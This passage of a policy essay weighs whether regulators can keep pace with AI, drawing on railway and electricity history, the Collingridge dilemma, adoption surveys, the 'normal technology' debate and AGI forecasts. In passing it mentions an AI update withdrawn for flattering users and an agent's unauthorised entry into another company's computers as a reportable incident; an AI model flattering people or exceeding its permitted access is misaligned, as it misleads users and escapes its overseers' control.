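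Merrill's account of why railway tariffs disappeared, in Kearney and colleagues' collection, suggests when stronger rules would be justified. He argues that tariffs made sense while people could not do business without the railway and had only one important supplier. Lorries and aircraft ended that dependence for most shippers. By this test, most people who use AI models do not yet need a utility regulator. Buyers of the most advanced chips come closer to needing one, as do developers who rent computing power from a company whose models compete with theirs. For the developers' problem, the Hepburn Act's restriction on railways that owned coal mines is a better precedent than general price controls. Regulators could require a cloud company to offer rival developers the same terms as its own model business. If they could not verify this, they could require it to keep its cloud and model businesses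 in separate companies.

The European Union has started with a milder measure, the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and applications to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. The Act does not cover the cost of rewriting software for another company's chips, although chips are the layer where customers have the fewest alternatives.

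## Judging whether institutions can keep pace with AI

The Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887, waited nineteen years for the power to set maximum railway rates. The delay hurt shippers, but railways still worked much as they had in 1887, so what the commission had learned was still useful. If an AI regulator waited even nineteen months for its powers, developers would have replaced most of the models it had studied.

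Whether institutions can keep pace with a new technology depends on how fast its use spreads, how fast it changes, and how fast institutions can notice a problem, find its cause, agree on a remedy and get companies to adopt it. Electricity spread slowly through American homes, and its main hazards, hot wires and poor insulation, hardly changed as it spread, so insurers and inspectors had time to learn. AI use is spreading much faster, and the models are changing even faster.

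### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find it hard to time their rules. When a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built firms, homes and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

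That power disappears as people build around a technology. An engineer may know a better route for a road but keep the old one because moving the houses and shops along it would cost too much. Something similar happens when one of several competing designs becomes standard. Around 1900 a motorist could choose between electric and petrol cars, but once petrol cars dominated, filling stations and mechanics depended on them. The WRR advises governments to watch for the period just before this happens, when problems have appeared but alternatives still exist.

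The dilemma applies unevenly to AI. A developer can change a hosted model for all its users overnight, far faster than anyone could change a road. But a hospital that has let its experienced clerks go cannot quickly replace them, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Early rules are therefore most valuable for irreversible steps, even if officials still know little about the consequences.

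The WRR accepts that technologies now spread around the world faster, but argues that embedding them in society is not necessarily faster, because people still have to learn to trust a technology, change how they work and settle their disputes about it. American opinion supports the point about trust. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults now use chatbots, yet 67 per cent have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024.

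Legislators have moved faster than the WRR's argument might suggest. California's SB 53 took effect just over three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But after a law passes, an institution still has to learn how to do its work. Congress passed a steamboat inspection law in 1838, and the United States did not have a workable national inspection service until 1871.

### How many people use AI

Electricity took about four decades to spread from almost none to 70 per cent of American households, and the telephone took about six, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Some households waited much longer than average. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that electricity reached farms more than 30 years after it reached cities.

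Estimates of AI use in the United States differ by a factor of about two. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated monitor, gives 62 per cent for May 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives 31.3 per cent for the first quarter. Stanford HAI's index contains both a high figure, 53 per cent, and a low one, 28.3 per cent.

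The 53 per cent figure is for the United States, not the world. Stanford HAI calls it "population-level adoption", but says in a footnote that it comes from surveys of people aged 18 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same research and identifies it as American. Worldwide use is much lower. Microsoft's latest estimate is 18.8 per cent of working-age people, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft puts the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent and ranks the United States 21st in the world.

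| Source | Share | Period | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | 62% | May 2026 | Americans who report using generative AI |
| Stanford HAI | 53% | 2025 | Americans aged 18 to 64 who report using it |
| Gottfried and colleagues | About 50% | February 2026 | American adults of any age who report using chatbots |
| Microsoft, via IT之家 | 33.0% | April to June 2026 | Working-age Americans, estimated from visits to AI tools |
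| Microsoft, via IT之家 | 18.8% | April to June 2026 | The same, worldwide |

Age probably explains much of the gap between the surveys. Gottfried and colleagues included people aged 65 and over, who make up a little under a quarter of American adults, and about three-quarters of that group never use chatbots. If the other quarter do, and half of all adults do, then about 57 per cent of adults under 65 use them. This is close to the other two survey figures, especially as use was still rising between February and May.

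Microsoft's figures are lower because they are based on recorded use instead of surveys. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft records visits to 19 AI tools, mainly on Windows computers, and then adjusts for phones and other devices. Someone who uses ChatGPT only on an iPhone is counted only through that adjustment. The result looks too low for the United States, where Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT at a time when Microsoft's estimate for all 19 tools combined was 31.3 per cent. Some people may exaggerate their use in surveys, but probably not by that much. The surveys are a better guide to the level of American use, though Microsoft's data are more useful for comparing countries.

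None of these totals measures how much people depend on AI, since a single visit can make someone a user. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that nearly 90 per cent of users use the tools every week, but only a quarter of users, or about 16 per cent of everyone surveyed, do so every day. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of all adults use AI daily. The surveys may have worded the question differently, so a fair estimate of daily use is between 15 and 25 per cent.

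### Rules at the same level of use

Another way to compare electricity with AI is by the rules each had when it reached the same share of Americans. The US Census Bureau's historical statistics record electricity in 8 per cent of homes in 1907 and 68 per cent in 1935. They give no figure for 1897, but the share was probably no more than a few per cent.

| Electricity rule | Homes with electricity | Same share had tried or used AI | Same share used AI daily |
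|---|---|---|---|
| National Electrical Code, 1897 | A few per cent | Early 2023 | Probably 2024 |
| First state utility commissions, 1907 | 8% | By March 2023 | About spring 2025 |
| Holding company act, 1935 | 68% | Perhaps around the end of 2026 | Not yet |

An earlier Pew survey, in March 2023, found that 14 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The dates for daily use are based on Epoch AI's estimate that 7.4 per cent of Americans used ChatGPT each day in March 2025, with more using other companies' models. The date for 68 per cent is extrapolated from the rise in reported use between 2025 and May 2026. That rise may not continue, because about seven in ten people who do not use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year.

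In early 2023 the United States had only a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which NIST had published that January. The EU's AI Act was still a draft. NIST's framework, unlike the electrical code of 1897, had no insurers to enforce it and no laboratory to test products.

By spring 2025 the EU's AI Act was law, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August, and no American law yet specifically regulated frontier developers. By comparison, a state utility commission in 1907 could already examine a company's accounts and control its prices. By late 2026 the EU could fine developers, and California required them to report serious incidents. No government had restructured the ownership of the AI industry as Congress did with the electricity industry after 1935, though competition between AI developers weakens the case for doing so.

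AI has acquired rules quickly if the delay is measured in years rather than users. The first state utility commissions came 25 years after public electricity supply began in 1882, while SB 53 took effect a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, about eight times as fast. Daily use of AI reached 8 per cent in roughly two and a quarter years, about eleven times as fast as electricity reached 8 per cent of homes, so legislators have nearly kept up with daily use. They are far behind if trying a chatbot counts as use, because AI passed 8 per cent within four months. SB 53 is also a much weaker instrument than a utility commission, so even the comparison based on daily use overstates how well legislators have kept up.

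Counts of wired homes and chatbot users measure very different things. Wiring a home meant paying an electrician and living with a lasting fire risk, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free and never return. The electricity figures also count households, while the AI figures count people. Daily chatbot use is a closer equivalent, but many wired homes in 1907 had only a few lamps, so they did not depend heavily on electricity either.

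Both sets of figures leave out people who were affected by the technology without choosing to use it. Overhead wires endangered pedestrians whose homes had no electricity, and an employer's AI system may reject an applicant who has never used a chatbot. Homes also adopted electricity later than streetcars, street lighting and factories, which already used a great deal of it in 1907, so the 8 per cent figure understates the importance of the industry the first commissions regulated.

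### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have more time than the adoption figures imply. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that consequential uses of AI will spread over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument, which has four main premises.

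AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a developer trains it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's World Bank talk based on the essay of the same name, divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the products, perhaps to make simple apps. Finally, individuals and organisations adapt to what the technology makes possible. Governments can intervene at any of these stages.

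This describes most economic effects well but some dangers less well, because a few early users are enough to cause harm. The four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened while the company was testing its models. A criminal could also use a model to attack a bank without waiting for banks to reorganise their work.

The second premise is that each stage can move only so fast. Companies need time to make a product reliable, users need time to learn it, and organisations and laws often change only when many people agree. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everybody involved knows the harm the delay causes. Electric motors brought factories modest gains while owners only replaced steam engines with them. The larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades.

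Narayanan and Kapoor support this premise with evidence of how little people used AI. Their original essay cited a study finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They later added that, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users tried them on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

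More recent business surveys partly support this. According to Stanford HAI, 70 per cent of surveyed organisations used generative AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10 per cent had deployed agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that executives surveyed in seven countries in mid-2026 expected little change. On balance, only 4 per cent of firms expected to start using AI within three years.

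Some of the evidence is weaker now that ChatGPT's growth has picked up again. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but then took about a year to reach 200 million, which suggested that curiosity had driven the early growth. But by Epoch AI's figures, ChatGPT went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 350 million that December and 500 million by April 2025.

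Software is the clearest exception to slow adaptation. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, but engineers there now mostly direct and review work they used to do themselves. The original essay had used software products as an example of work that still needed a lot of manual coding. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique by oliviahelens, argues that events disproved this within a year.

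But software may be a poor guide to other work. Programmers work entirely on computers, can test a result within seconds and usually need no regulator's approval. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, argues that in tests of AI, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work of a profession. Anthropic's engineers also face unusually few obstacles, since they work for the company that makes the model. A hospital has to protect patient records, train its staff and satisfy its insurer before it can change as much.

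The third premise is that better models will not remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the debate and presents the opposing view that a sufficiently capable system might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of its own introduction, while competition pushed everyone to adopt it. The review finds the current evidence mixed. A system that could learn a hospital's procedures as a new employee does would remove much of the delay in training and integration, but not the need for a licence or a patient's consent. The premise is therefore stronger for legal limits than for technical and organisational ones.

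The fourth premise concerns AI that improves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. They also thought outside limits would keep such a process from producing superintelligence, though they conceded their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Nowhere close" is therefore no longer accurate, although people still supervise this work, so it is not full recursive self-improvement.

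oliviahelens also objects that slow change can still be unlike anything before it. Earlier tools helped people to think, whereas AI can do some of the thinking for them, and slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology. This is a reasonable objection to the word "normal". It does not show that hospitals or courts will change quickly.

The argument that AI diffuses slowly seems largely right about hospitals and courts, but wrong about software and AI research. Slow diffusion gives regulators time to prepare for changes in hospitals and courts, but it does not slow the development of the models that regulators have to understand.

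### What forecasts imply for regulators

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at above 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. He uses the term for an AI system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Two days later, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

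These forecasts conflict less than they seem. Legg predicted what a system could do, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is about how much work AI will take over. Both could be right if a capable system arrives by 2028 and the economy then needs a decade or more to make full use of it, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Regulators still have to plan for a wide range of dates. Europe's committee needed about five years to produce its first AI standard with legal force. A similar effort begun today would finish around the end of 2031, several years after Legg's forecast date but well before Erdil's median. A reporting duty that a legislature could pass and enforce within 18 months would be useful in either case. That is a reason to start with the quick measures while continuing the slow ones, since the later date may prove correct.

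### How speed affects each mechanism

Suppose a regulator needs L years to learn enough about a design to write a good rule, and the design stays in use for T years. The rule is then useful for a fraction 1 − L/T of the design's life, or not at all if L is greater than T. If learning takes three years, a rule for a boiler that stays in use for 30 years is useful for 90 per cent of that time, but a rule for an AI model that its developer replaces after one year arrives two years too late. This calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some lessons carry over to new models, which share many of their predecessors' faults.

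| Mechanism | What it needs before it works well | Damage from rapid technical change |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions on reasonable care | Years of similar cases | Severe |
| Insurance premiums based on past losses | Years of comparable claims | Severe |
| Detailed technical standards | A stable design and a repeatable test | Severe |
| Compulsory safety equipment | A device that engineers have proved and agreed on | Moderate |
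| Accident investigation | Records of the version involved | Moderate |
| Incident and outage reporting | A definition of what to report | Small |
| Inspectors' right of access | Legal authority and skilled staff | Small |
| Rules with adjustable thresholds | An official who can and does adjust them | Small |

Courts have the most trouble keeping pace with AI because they learn from one completed case at a time. By the time Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia, it had changed who could use its chatbots and how, so a judgment would have described a version of the product that no longer existed. This delay is less of a problem under strict liability than under negligence, because a court does not have to work out what a careful developer would have done with a model from two years before.

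Insurers have a similar difficulty setting premiums. A boiler insurer could base its prices on twenty years of explosions, but an insurer pricing cover for an AI agent that can make payments can learn little from claims about a 2024 chatbot.

Although rapid technical change makes accident investigators' work harder, rapid adoption can help them by exposing faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes harm in one of every ten million conversations. At a million conversations a day, it appears about once every ten days, and investigators may need months to see a pattern. At a billion a day, it appears a hundred times daily. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, partly because so many people had noticed the problem. But wide use also means that many more people are harmed before anyone reacts, and it does little to reveal slow harm, such as the loss of a skill over several years.

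Reporting duties and access rights go out of date more slowly because legislators can write them without knowing how the next model will work. For example, a duty to report an agent's unauthorised entry into another company's computers applies to next year's model as well as this year's. Such duties still need updating, since a definition can miss a new kind of incident.

Adjustable rules help institutions keep pace. The European Commission can change the computing threshold that brings a model under the AI Act's strictest duties, much as the Interstate Commerce Commission raised the share of a train's cars that had to use power brakes. But such a power helps only if officials use it, and companies need some notice before the threshold changes.

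The mechanisms that hold up best when technology changes quickly mainly produce information. An incident report may show that competition is pushing every developer to shorten its tests, but it does not stop them. Fixing structural failures usually requires a rule that binds all competitors or changes who owns what, and rapid change also makes those rules harder to carry out. The restructuring of the electricity holding companies took seventeen years, ending in 1952. If businesses come to depend on one company's models and cloud services within three years, a remedy that takes that long will cost them much more. This is Collingridge's problem of power, which better information about the models does not solve.

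### Using AI to speed up oversight

AI can also make institutions faster. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For some libraries, it first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

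An inspector does not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every logical step and rejects the proof if one fails. People still have to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure. Such proofs could in principle have caught the fault that spread through AT&T's telephone switches in 1990. They cannot yet show that a language model will not deceive anyone, because nobody knows how to state that property precisely enough.

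Regulators could also use AI to read what companies send them. A model could compare every incident report with every earlier one, much as Anthropic used Claude to search its own transcripts. This would shorten the search for common causes, which took the railway commission years. People would still need to check a sample of the results, preferably with help from a different developer's model, since similar models tend to miss the same things.

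Companies will have the same AI tools as their regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in law and scientific research, where competition is intense, greater productivity often feeds an arms race and brings society little benefit. A developer could answer an agency's AI-written questions with thousands of pages of AI-written replies, and the agency might finish no sooner than before. Fixed reporting forms, length limits and direct access to the original records would help.

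Some delays also serve a purpose. A model could draft a technical standard in an afternoon, but the small firms and consumer groups affected by the standard would still need weeks to read it, try it out and object. A regulator that skipped this step would save time but might produce a rule that few people understood or accepted.
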